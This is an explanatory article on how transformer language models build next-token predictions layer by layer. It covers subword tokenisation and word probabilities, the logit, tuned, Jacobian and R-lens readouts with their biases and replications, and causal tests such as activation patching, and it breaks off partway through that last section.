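# How Transformer Language Models Form Next-Token Predictions Layer by Layer

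## What a transformer predicts, and why words come in pieces

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every unit that could come next. These units, called tokens, are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model has a stack of layers between input and output, 12 in a small version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and 96 in the largest. Each layer adds to a list of numbers that all the layers share. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, examine this list partway through the stack to learn at what depth a prediction appears and which parts of the network produce it.

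The model predicts a single token at a time. To write a sentence, a program picks a token using the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example "Thanks for all the", with "fish" as a candidate for the next word. Software cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary. The embedding matrix holds a row of $d$ learned numbers for every vocabulary token, and the model fetches one row per input token ($d$ was 512 in the original transformer of 2017). Some models then add a vector for the token's position in the text, while others encode position later, inside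 attention. Each position $i$ now has a starting vector $h_i^{0}$. This vector has $d$ numbers at every layer and is called the residual stream.

Layer $\ell$ adds to it twice:

$$m_i^{\ell}=h_i^{\ell-1}+\mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}(h_1^{\ell-1},\dots,h_i^{\ell-1})$$

$$h_i^{\ell}=m_i^{\ell}+\mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(m_i^{\ell})$$

Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head compares the vector at position $i$ with the vectors at all positions up to $i$, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds a transformed weighted average to the stream at $i$. Later positions get no weight, so the state at "all" in the example cannot depend on the "the" that follows it.

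The MLP, or feed-forward part, processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the MLP's neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activation. Attention and the MLP both work on a normalised copy of the stream, a step the equations leave out.

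Every head and MLP adds its output to the vector without overwriting it, so the last state is the sum of the embedding and all of those outputs. A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) treats the residual stream as the only channel through which components pass information across layers and positions.

After the last layer $L$, the model normalises the state at the final position $n$ once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives one score per vocabulary token. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. In the form that *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses, with LN for the normalisation:

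$$u=W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_n^{L}),\qquad p(v)=\frac{e^{u_v}}{\sum_{w}e^{u_w}}$$

The score $u_v$ is the logit of token $v$. Only differences between logits matter, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. A lead of one logit makes a token about 2.7 times as probable as its rival. (Lenses, the methods for reading a prediction from a middle layer, produce such scores from an earlier state.)

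Because the final state is a sum, researchers can also split a logit into parts. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, write a token's logit as the contribution of the embedding plus one contribution from each attention block and each MLP. In one sentence, they traced GPT-2 Small's preference for "has" over "have" back to "report", the singular noun the verb must agree with. The split requires treating normalisation as a linear step (plus a constant). Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that this works only if the quantity normalisation divides by, which depends on the whole vector, is treated as fixed. The parts also measure only direct effects on the logit, although a head in layer 3 may matter mostly because it changes what layer 10 computes.

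Three measures of a distribution recur throughout this literature:

- Surprisal is the negative log probability of the token that occurs, $-\log p(v)$. A token with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits.
- Entropy is the average surprisal, $-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token has the same share.
- KL divergence, $\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$, measures how far a distribution $q$ lies from a reference $p$. It is zero only when the two are identical, and swapping them generally changes the result.

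### Why the vocabulary contains fragments

A vocabulary of whole words would never be complete. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the number of distinct words keeps growing with the amount of text, and that one collection of a trillion words contains 13 million distinct words that appear at least 40 times each. Most models therefore use subword tokens. A common way to build the vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a training text into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a size of perhaps 50,000 to 200,000. Merges normally stay inside a word, and the space before a word counts as part of it.

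Frequent words end up whole and rare ones in pieces. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) has the sentence "tiktoken is great!", which the tokenizer for the model GPT-4o cuts like this, with ␣ for a space:

`t | ikt | oken | ␣is | ␣great | !`

"Great" is one token. "Tiktoken", the name of a piece of software, is three, and none of the splits follows its meaning. The tokenizer, not the language, determines where words are split. In "antidisestablishmentarianism", the GPT-3 tokenizer keeps "establishment" whole, while GPT-4o's splits it into "est" and "ablishment". When Anthropic changed its tokenizer for Claude Opus 4.7, the same text produced up to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, according to the company's announcement, quoted in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (Willison, 2026).

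A word-initial token begins a new word and usually includes a leading space, like "␣great". A continuation token, such as "oken", extends a word already begun.

Splitting a word also lowers the probability a model gives it. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*. Tokenizers add tokens in ranked order and stop at an arbitrary vocabulary size, so the researchers could compare strings that just made the list with similar strings that just missed it. In small models, having its own token made a string up to 17 times as probable. At 850 million parameters, the factor was about 2.7. A perfect model would show no gap. In any comparison between whole words and split words, part of the difference may therefore come from the split itself.

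### Whether the word has ended

Nothing in the input marks a word as finished. After "␣mark" the text may go on with "er", and the word was "marker" all along. It may also go on with "␣on" or a full stop, and then the word was "mark". The model has to spread its probability over all of these at once. Here is an invented distribution for the token after "She saw the mark":

| Next token | Probability | Effect on "mark" |
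|---|---|---|
| er | 0.25 | continues it |
| ings | 0.10 | continues it |
| other continuation tokens | 0.05 | continue it |
| ␣on | 0.20 | ends it |
| ␣left | 0.10 | ends it |
| other word-initial tokens | 0.15 | end it |
| . | 0.10 | ends it |
| , | 0.05 | ends it |

The probabilities of the word-initial tokens and the punctuation add up to 0.60, which is the probability that the word has ended. (An end-of-text symbol would count as well.) But the single most probable token is "er", which continues the word, so someone who looked only at the top of the list would wrongly conclude that the word is more likely to continue than to end.

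This complicates calculating the probability of a word. Suppose the model gave "␣mark" a probability of 0.02 after "She saw the". That 0.02 covers every word that begins with this token. The usual method multiplies the probabilities of a word's tokens, which gives 0.02 for "mark" and, say, 0.005 for "marker" and 0.002 for "markings". These add up to 0.027, more than the 0.02 they should share. Oh and Schuler (2024) prove in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* that word probabilities calculated this way can sum to more than one.

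The paper's example compares "I was a matron in France" with "I was a mat in France". "Matron" fits better, but its tokens are "␣mat" and "ron", so the usual method can never give it a higher probability than "mat". After "␣mat", "ron" is very likely, which leaves "␣in" with a low probability. Part of the improbability of "mat" is therefore counted one word late, at "in".

Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derive the correct formula for tokenizers that mark the beginnings of words. Write $s^w$ for the tokens of word $w$, $c$ for the preceding text, and $B(x)$ for the total probability, after text $x$, of all the tokens that show the last word to be over. Then

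$$p(w\mid c)=p(s^w\mid c)\cdot\frac{B(c\,s^w)}{B(c)}$$

The numerator includes the probability that the new word ends where it should. The denominator is needed because the formula treats the previous word as complete, while the model still gave some probability to a continuation of "the". If $B$ is 0.96 after "the", the probability of "mark" is 0.02 × 0.60 / 0.96 = 0.0125, and its surprisal rises from 5.6 bits to 6.3. The model already computes every number in the formula, so the correction adds almost no computation.

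The correction's practical effect is less clear. Psycholinguists use surprisal to predict how long people take to read a word, and Pimentel and Meister found that the corrected values predicted reading times slightly but consistently better across four datasets. Oh and Schuler, using essentially the same correction, found slightly worse predictions on two of those datasets, and suspect that the different statistical baselines explain the disagreement. The correction should matter most where a plain space is unlikely, such as at the end of a clause, where the model gives a comma a high probability.

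### Where the leading space misleads

The leading space stands for the start of a new word, but this fails in some ordinary cases. What counts as a word is partly a choice, and Pimentel and Meister require only fixed rules for splitting a string of characters into words. If white space is the only boundary, "mark." with its full stop is one word, and the probability in the table that plain "mark" is complete drops from 0.60 to 0.45.

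The first word of a text has no space before it. In OpenAI's example, the "t" that starts "tiktoken" therefore looks like a continuation token, even though nothing precedes it. Jurafsky and Martin note that "anyhow" is one token in the middle of a sentence but two, "Any" and "how", at the start. First words need a separate formula, and the same problem occurs after a line break or an opening quotation mark.

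Tokenizers differ in how they handle numbers. In "2 + 2 = 4", older OpenAI tokenizers produce "␣4" as one token. Newer ones produce the space and "4" as separate tokens, so the "4" would count as a continuation under the leading-space test. Tokenizers also tend to split long numbers into groups of three digits, so after "123" the model's prediction has to allow for both more digits and the end of the number.

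The test is nearly useless in code. For example, `model.fit(x)` contains three names and no spaces. If punctuation counts as a boundary, "model" ends at the dot, but "fit" then starts a word without a leading space, so a researcher has to check the preceding token to recognise it as the start of a word. Hyphens cause a similar problem. Linguists usually treat "mother-in-law" as one grammatical word, and splitting at white space keeps it whole, but a punctuation rule ends the word at "mother".

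Chinese and Japanese put no spaces between words, so by the leading-space test a whole paragraph is a single word. The Chinese sentence for "Yao Ming reaches the finals" has three words by one standard for marking up text and five by another, and some systems count its seven characters instead. Token boundaries don't reliably show where words begin either. In the Japanese greeting お誕生日おめでとう ("happy birthday"), GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the character 誕 into two tokens and joins the next two characters, 生日, into one. To distinguish word-initial from continuation tokens in these languages, researchers must first choose a standard for where words begin.

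Some newer tokenizers depart from this scheme in English too. SuperBPE, which Jurafsky and Martin describe, allows merges across spaces in a second stage, so one token can hold several words.

### Assembling a word and predicting its next piece

Besides predicting the next piece, a model combines the pieces of words it has received. In "I was a matron in France", attention at "␣mat" cannot reach "ron", so no layer at that position can combine the two tokens. The most the model can do there is give "ron" a high probability. At the next position both pieces are available, and the layers can build a representation of "matron" from them. Interpretability researchers call this process detokenization, though in papers on tokenizers the term means turning tokens back into text. The model must also predict "␣in" from the vector at "ron".

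Both jobs thus share one residual stream. Jurafsky and Martin describe the stream as representing the current token in the early layers and usually the following token in the highest layers, because training rewards the prediction made at the end. This is plausible as a general tendency, but it doesn't specify where the change happens or whether it is gradual. Success at one job is also weak evidence of success at the other. A model might predict "ron" only because it often follows "␣mat" in print, without representing the whole word. It might also give "ron" almost no chance at "␣mat" and still assemble "matron" without difficulty at the next position.

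## Reading a prediction from a middle layer

The state at a position has the same number of entries after every layer, so researchers can take the step that turns the last state into scores and run it on an earlier one. This method is the logit lens. It takes the state $h^{\ell}$ after layer $\ell$, skips the remaining layers, and applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding:

$$q^{\ell}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h^{\ell})\big)$$

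The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as if the model had stopped at layer $\ell$. At the last layer, this distribution equals the model's actual output. The distributions from successive layers form the prediction trajectory.

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020), running the largest GPT-2 (48 layers, 1,600 numbers per state) on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses, often close to the final distribution well before the last layer. After "an aut", the beginning of "autoregressive", the lens first gave "oreceptor" (as in "autoreceptor", a part of a nerve cell) and later the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it gave "million" and later a comma, where the paper has "billion".

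nostalgebraist had expected the early layers to resemble the input token and the late ones the output, with a gradual change between them. Instead, the state after the first layer already looked more like the final output than like the input. An addendum to the post weakened this finding. KL divergence depends on which distribution serves as the reference, and measured from the input the jump was far smaller. Input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands in a vocabulary of about 50,000, so the model had not simply discarded them.

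The logit lens is not guaranteed to work. As the post points out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and undo the rotation later, which would leave its outputs unchanged but make the method return gibberish. According to the post, the logit lens works on GPT-2 because each layer only adds to the state, and because training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over one big one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found some support for this explanation. In Pythia 6.9B, an open model, every layer's update pointed in a direction that lowers the prediction error at least 95% of the time, though the alignment was weak.

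### A worked example

A simple example is a model with two numbers per state, a vocabulary of three tokens and no normalisation. The rows of its unembedding matrix are $A=(1,0)$, $B=(0,1)$ and $C=(-1,-1)$. A token's logit is the dot product of its row and the state, so A's logit is the first number, B's is the second, and C's is minus their sum.

| After layer | State | Logits of A, B, C | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) |
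|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 2, 1, −3 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.005 |
| 3 | (2, 3) | 2, 3, −5 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.0002 |
| 4 | (0, 3) | 0, 3, −3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.002 |

The model ends up predicting B, whose probability after layers 1 to 4 is 0.31, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.95. Layer 2 raises B's logit by 1, but B becomes less probable because the same layer raises A's logit by 1.5. Layer 4 leaves B's logit at 3, but B's probability rises from 0.73 to 0.95 because the layer lowers A's logit. Someone who plotted only B's probability would wrongly conclude that layer 2 lowers B's logit and layer 4 raises it. The probabilities therefore need to be read alongside the logits.

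The example also assumes that a large first number means A after every layer. If layer 3 stored its support for B in the first number, as (3, 0), and layer 4 moved it to the second, the lens would give A a probability of 0.95 at layer 3. The model would then appear to change its prediction from A to B at layer 4, even though only the position of its support for B had changed.

### Where the logit lens fails

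The logit lens works better on GPT-2 than on some other models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model of similar design, Belrose and colleagues show an example text in which the lens gives no sensible predictions before layer 21. On BLOOM, a multilingual model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, the lens's top-ranked token is often the input token in more than half of the layers. Taken at face value, this would suggest that these layers often predict a repeat of the input token.

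The lens can also systematically favour the wrong tokens. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each vocabulary token over a large sample of text, once for the lens at a given layer and once for the model's output. They then computed the KL divergence between the two sets of averages, which would be zero for an unbiased lens. For GPT-Neo-2.7B it was about 4 to 5 bits in most layers, even though they used a more favourable version of the lens that still runs the model's last layer. This means that the lens gives tokens in the model's output 16 to 32 times less probability than the output does, on (geometric) average. By comparison, the divergence between the outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, is 0.0068 bits.

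Part of the explanation is that the numbers in the state gradually change meaning from layer to layer. The researchers compared layers by their covariance matrices, which record how strongly each pair of numbers in the state varies together. The further apart two layers were, the less similar their matrices were, and the last layer often differed sharply from the ones before it. A few numbers in the state also vary far more than the rest. In Pythia 12B, two such outliers appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison unless they are removed. An unembedding fitted to the last layer can produce misleading predictions from states in which these outliers are missing or have other values.

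Belrose and colleagues argue that a biased trajectory can't be interpreted as a belief that changes as evidence comes in, such as the model favoring A after layer 2 and switching to B after processing more of the context. A rational agent's probability for an event already equals the average of the probabilities it expects to hold later. For example, if you know that you will be more confident tomorrow whatever you learn, you should be more confident today.

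Suppose, for illustration, that the lens at layer 10 gives "␣the" an average probability of 1% and the output gives it 4%. You can then predict, before seeing any text, that the probability of "␣the" will rise on average between layer 10 and the output. If the output's average is close to how often "␣the" actually occurs, a bookmaker who offered bets at layer 10's odds would steadily lose money to a customer who always bet on "␣the". Philosophers call such a losing set of bets a Dutch book and use it to test whether someone's probabilities are rational.

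The argument is about the readout and doesn't settle how well the model itself handles evidence. Training rewards only the final output, so no middle layer needs to encode sensible probabilities. Before treating the late rise of a common token as a step in the model's processing, a researcher should check whether the lens underestimates that token's probability at earlier layers in all contexts. Even an unbiased lens could get every token's average probability right and still make predictable errors in particular places, such as after a comma.

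### The tuned lens

The tuned lens is an attempt to repair these faults. Write $F^{k}$ for everything that layer $k$ adds to the state. The last state is then

$$h^{L}=h^{\ell}+\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}F^{k}$$

The logit lens sets the sum to zero. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, place it within a general method for splitting a model's computation into explicit paths from input to output and a remainder. But zero is a strange value for the sum if the later layers add much the same vector to every state. Belrose and colleagues therefore first replace it with a learned constant $b^{\ell}$. To correct for drift they also multiply the state by a learned matrix $A^{\ell}$, which translates the notation of layer $\ell$ into that of the last layer:

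$$q^{\ell}_{\text{tuned}}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(A^{\ell}h^{\ell}+b^{\ell})\big)$$

A matrix multiplication plus a constant is called an affine map, and each layer gets its own. The model's weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only $A^{\ell}$ and $b^{\ell}$, to minimise the average KL divergence from the model's final distribution $p$ to the lens's:

$$\min_{A^{\ell},\,b^{\ell}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q^{\ell}_{\text{tuned}})\big]$$

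The map is trained to match the model's output, even when that output is wrong about the text. If it were trained on the actual next tokens, it could learn facts about language that the model has not learned, and the lens's predictions would then reflect those facts.

Every map starts as the identity, so the lens is a logit lens before training. Training took 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens, and the researchers could fit all the maps for a model in under an hour on eight GPUs. Keeping the model's own unembedding greatly reduces the number of parameters to train. For the largest GPT-2, the matrix for each layer has 2.6 million entries, while a new unembedding would have 80 million.

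The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens, and its predictions had lower perplexity in all the model families tested. Perplexity is the exponential of average surprisal, so lower is better. The tuned lens also gave usable readings for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. A map trained for one layer usually worked only modestly worse on nearby layers. Maps trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model built from it, and did about as well on chat data as maps trained on Vicuna itself.

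A trained map might match the model's output by using a pattern in the states that the model itself never uses. Belrose and colleagues ran two causal tests of this. They first searched for the directions in the residual stream on which the tuned lens depends most. They erased each direction by replacing the state's component along it with the average value over a dataset, and measured how much the lens's output changed. Then they erased the same directions inside the model and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions that mattered most to the lens also tended to matter most to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction was important to the lens but unimportant to the model. Every direction had at least a small effect on the model, including those that the lens nearly ignored.

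The other test compared how the lens's distribution and the model's change when a layer's state is altered. In Pythia 160M, the researchers took the ten most important directions at a layer and replaced the state's components along them with values from an unrelated text, a form of activation patching. The two changes agreed more closely in later layers, and at every layer the agreement was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

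### Whether the tuned lens makes its own prediction

These tests show that the tuned lens uses information the model also uses, but not whether the model has already formed the prediction the lens displays.

Suppose that layer 4 of the worked example adds (−2, 0) to every state, whatever the text. A tuned lens at layer 3 would learn this constant and give B a probability of 0.95, while the logit lens gives 0.73. One can take 0.73 as the model's prediction after layer 3, because the state does not yet include the constant. But the constant carries no information about the text, so one can also argue that the state already contains all the information the final prediction uses, and that 0.95 is the fairer figure. As long as the later layers add only a constant, the choice is mostly a question of definition.

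When the later layers do something that depends on the text, a lens may display a prediction that the model has not yet formed. For example, a model that completes "The currency of the country whose capital is Oslo is the" with "krone" may first work out "Norway". An affine map cannot carry out every calculation that the later layers can. For instance, it cannot respond to a combination of two features while ignoring each of them alone. But it can learn that states with some information about "Norway" tend to lead to "krone", that states with some information about "currency" do too, and add the two effects. The lens would then display "krone" at a layer where the model has represented "Norway" and "currency" but has not yet combined them. Such a lens would still pass both causal tests. If a researcher erased "Norway" from the state, "krone" would become less probable in both the lens and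 the model.

A control in the appendix of the tuned lens paper suggests that the maps add some coherence of their own. Belrose and colleagues took directions from the attention weights of a small Pythia model, listed the tokens that each direction promotes, and scored how similar in meaning the tokens were. They did the same with shuffled weights, which should promote no coherent set of tokens. With the logit lens, the real directions scored 0.116 and the shuffled ones 0.070. With the tuned lens, the scores were 0.167 and 0.116, so the shuffled directions scored as high as the real ones had with the logit lens. The tuned lens is still informative, because the gap between real and shuffled weights grew slightly, but a sensible-looking list of tokens is weak evidence on its own.

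Later studies disagree about whether the tuned lens shows a model's intermediate steps. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers found that on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output. They consider it less useful than the plain logit lens for inspecting such steps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives the same warning. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports a case where the tuned lens did show the steps, in a model that completes "the best of times" with "worst". The relevant components make sense only in layers 9 to 11 under the logit lens, but from layer 3 under the tuned lens, which reads a unit in layer 5 as "opposite". The tuned lens didn't simply jump to the answer in this case, since "worst" reached the top rank only in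 the final layers.

The two results are compatible because the first concerns the whole state, while the second mostly concerns what single components write. But when a readout appears six layers earlier, the trained map may be decoding content already in the state or performing a step of the computation itself, and the lens alone can't show which. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) takes the cautious view, which seems right, that both lenses measure how accessible a prediction is to a particular readout, and that neither identifies the layers that compute it.

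A lens can also miss information that controls the output. *interpreting GPT* has an early example. The test text mentions that "plasma" can mean a state of matter, and a second sentence breaks off after "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma", but the word becomes the lens's top prediction only in the last layers. The model must have kept the earlier "plasma" in some form that the lens didn't show as a prediction.

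*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which push a model to perform a task when researchers add them to the residual stream. A lens applied to these vectors rarely shows the right answers. Using a trained lens instead of the logit lens helped most in one Mistral-family model, where the share of correct tokens rose only from 3.4% to 5.3%. The trained lens could rescale each number in the state but not mix them. The paper considers this a stricter test, which would make the failure more telling. It seems more plausible that the test is weaker, since a full affine map might find answers that this lens misses.

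### The undertrained lenses

Most researchers use the ready-made tuned lenses that Belrose and colleagues released for common models, and these may also be poorly trained. *The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026) reports that the November 2025 version of the tuned lens paper describes them as severely undertrained. Lenses trained with Muon, a newer optimisation method, came much closer to the models' outputs.

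Stopping a tuned lens's training too soon changes any number that depends on how early the lens matches the final output, but not the measured bias of 4 to 5 bits, which describes the logit lens. Because training starts from the identity, an undertrained lens will probably lie somewhere between the logit lens and a fully trained one, and would make predictions appear at later layers than they should. More training would fix that, but it would also make the maps better at anticipating what the later layers will do, so a closer match to the output doesn't prove that the lens describes the middle layers more accurately.

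Several later findings use the released lenses or lenses trained the same way. In 2025, Kuribayashi and colleagues compared each layer's surprisal with human reading times in 30 models, using the released lenses for 14 of them. Riccio and Maturo used the released lenses for all ten of their trained models. They located the depth around which each word's surprisal changes, and found that people read words with late changes slightly more slowly than equally surprising words with early changes. When they left out the lens prediction from before the first layer, including this depth improved the prediction of reading times by 0.19 thousandths of a nat per word (a nat is about 1.44 bits). When they used the logit lens instead of the tuned lens throughout, the improvement was 0.01 thousandths, which is indistinguishable from zero. The result therefore depends on the trained maps, and its size with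 better maps is unknown.

*What do your logits know?* (2026) trained new lenses but copied all the original training settings. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* also used 250 steps of the same size. Neither study used the released files, but the same short training may have left their lenses with the same fault. Some of the evidence for geometric phases across a model's depth also relies on trained lenses.

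### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's researchers published a different kind of lens in July 2026. Instead of fitting a map to the model's outputs, they measure what a small change to a middle state does to the final states. In calculus, the matrix that records how each output of a function responds to a small change in each input is the function's Jacobian. The Jacobian lens uses an average of such matrices:

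$$J_{\ell}=\mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h^{L}_{t'}}{\partial h^{\ell}_{t}}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the position of the middle state and $t'$ is the same position or any later one. The average runs over all such pairs in a thousand prompts, which resemble the text that models are trained on. The readout then has a familiar form:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h^{\ell})=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(J_{\ell}h^{\ell})\big)$$

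If $J_{\ell}$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Averaging is meant to separate a representation's general effect on the output from its effect in a particular prompt. In a single prompt, a representation of "Norway" might affect the output only by making "krone" more likely. But over many prompts, its most consistent effect should be to make the model output "Norway".

Unlike the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens doesn't account for a layer that adds the same vector to every state, because the addition doesn't change the derivative. If layer 4 of the worked example adds (−2, 0) to every state, then $J_3$ is the identity, and the Jacobian lens gives B a probability of 0.73, as the logit lens does. The Jacobian lens has no counterpart to $b^{\ell}$, which the tuned lens uses to remove this bias. Both lenses can correct for changes in how layers represent the same information. If the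 later layers swap the two numbers in the state, $J_3$ swaps them too, and so does a well-trained tuned lens.

Because $t'$ includes later positions, the lens shows what a state disposes the model to say now or later, which is not the same as its prediction for the next token. In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook" inside "crookedly", the top entry was "orange" across a range of layers. It switched to "edly", the piece that completes the word, only in the final layers. "Orange" was never a serious candidate for the next token. A researcher who treated the middle readouts as a prediction trajectory would wrongly conclude that "edly" had replaced "orange" as the model's prediction, when the model was concentrating on citrus and copying the sentence at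 the same time.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses what the lens displays. They prompted it to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer", and the model output "Soccer". When they replaced the state's component along the lens's "Soccer" direction with an equal component along the "Rugby" direction, the model output "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most probable outputs in 88% of trials. This is stronger evidence that the model uses what the lens displays than a readout alone, though it applies to words the model is about to output, where the lens should work best.

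The method treats the effect of a state as linear and independent of context, which can only be roughly true of a deep network. It has one direction per vocabulary token, so a concept whose name takes several tokens has no direction of its own. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts were mostly noise. The researchers also used the readouts to divide the layers into bands. The content they could express with a few lens directions never made up more than 10% of the variation in the states. They found that the logit lens captured much of the same content, though less reliably and mainly in later layers. The method's advantage seems to come largely from counting effects at later positions, since variants that count only the present position scored just slightly better than the logit lens.

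### The R-lens and the replications

The noise in the early layers might mean that those layers contain nothing a lens could translate into words. It might also come from the way the Jacobian is computed. The calculation works backwards from the last layer, multiplying in the derivative of each layer, so errors accumulate by the time it reaches the early layers.

A revision called the R-lens changes only this backward calculation. It treats the quantity that normalisation divides by as fixed, the same simplification researchers use to split a logit into parts. It also replaces the slope of the MLP's nonlinear function with a simpler factor. Where an MLP multiplies two branches together, it gives each branch half of the credit for the result.

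The R-lens had the expected intermediate concept among its top ten tokens more often than the Jacobian lens in every model tested except the two smallest, and its advantage grew with model size. For "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at the token "sushi" by layer 2, while the Jacobian lens did not show it until layer 14. At the misspelled word "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, but the Jacobian lens never showed the correct spelling.

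An earlier readout is not necessarily more faithful, as the tuned lens shows, but the R-lens also did better in a causal test on 30 two-step questions. For nearly all the models, removing the R-lens's direction for the intermediate concept reduced the share of correct answers much more than removing the direction from either of the other two lenses. So at least some of what the R-lens finds earlier is real, and the Jacobian lens missed it. A statement like "the model identifies the country at layer 14" can therefore be off by a dozen layers because of the lens alone.

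Attempts to reproduce the Jacobian lens have had mixed results. A replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B recovered the main phenomena with only 25 short prompts. Another on GPT-2 failed. It compared how highly each lens ranked the token that the model would finally choose, using 60 prompts that had not been used for fitting. The logit lens ranked that token higher at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. In the early layers of the small model, the Jacobian lens typically ranked it in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it between 1 and 43.

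A programming error is an unlikely explanation. With the identity matrix in place of $J_{\ell}$, the code reproduced the logit lens exactly, and its derivatives matched the effects of actually making small changes to the network. A shortage of data is also an unlikely explanation. The replication began with 30 sequences and got nearly the same result with 150, and Anthropic's comparisons suggest that ten prompts work almost as well as a thousand. Leaving the first 32 positions of each sequence out of the average improved the typical rank in the early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but the logit lens still did better at every layer.

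The choice of test explains part of the Jacobian lens's failure. The logit lens is designed to rank the next token, and it works unusually well on GPT-2. But the Jacobian lens also did worse on the tokens one to five places further ahead, which it should be good at finding. GPT-2 medium has 355 million parameters, far fewer than the models on which the Jacobian lens succeeded. The Jacobian lens may need a model large enough to hold intermediate concepts in a consistent form, though nobody has shown how large that is. The logit lens is the better choice for tracing next-token predictions in GPT-2.

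The same replication exposed a weakness in the usual way of scoring lenses. Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in $J_{\ell}$ made the Jacobian lens score best at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, it had only nine different top tokens, all fillers such as commas and spaces. These tokens are so common that always ranking them highly gives a good average score. A lens can therefore appear to find the model's prediction early when it only ranks frequent tokens highly, so a comparison between lenses should include a baseline that ranks tokens by frequency alone.

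## Testing what a layer does by changing it

A lens reads a state without changing it, so it can't show whether later layers use the information it reads. *MicroLens* (2026) gives an example with questions whose unstated middle step is Texas. A lens could read "Texas" at the token "Dallas" from layer 7, and also at the last token of the prompt. Swapping "Texas" for something else at "Dallas" redirected the model's answer 92–98% of the time. Past a certain depth, the same swap at the last token almost never changed the answer, although "Texas" was just as readable there.

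*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the states at the objects' positions also changed the model's count, even though a trained classifier could recover little about the count from those states. In the last layer, the classifier could read the count easily, but changing the states had no effect.

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) compared reading a variable with changing it at eight points in the training of six Pythia models. A classifier could read the variable almost perfectly from the first point on. But adding the classifier's direction to the residual stream had no clear effect, compared with adding random directions, in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training point. The models may still have used the variable, because the direction that best separates two classes may not be the one that later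 layers use.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". To find where the model represents the landmark, a researcher would:

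1. Run the model on the source prompt, about the Eiffel Tower, and save its internal states.
2. Run it on the target prompt, about the Colosseum, and record the output.
3. Choose a layer, a token position and a component, such as the output of one MLP.
4. Run the target prompt again, but overwrite the chosen state with the saved one. The rest of the network then computes as usual.
5. Measure how far the output has moved towards "Paris", and repeat for other places.

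The choice of component matters because the residual stream contains everything added so far, while an MLP's output contains only that MLP's contribution. Token positions also have to match, so Zhang and Nanda swap names that split into the same number of tokens.

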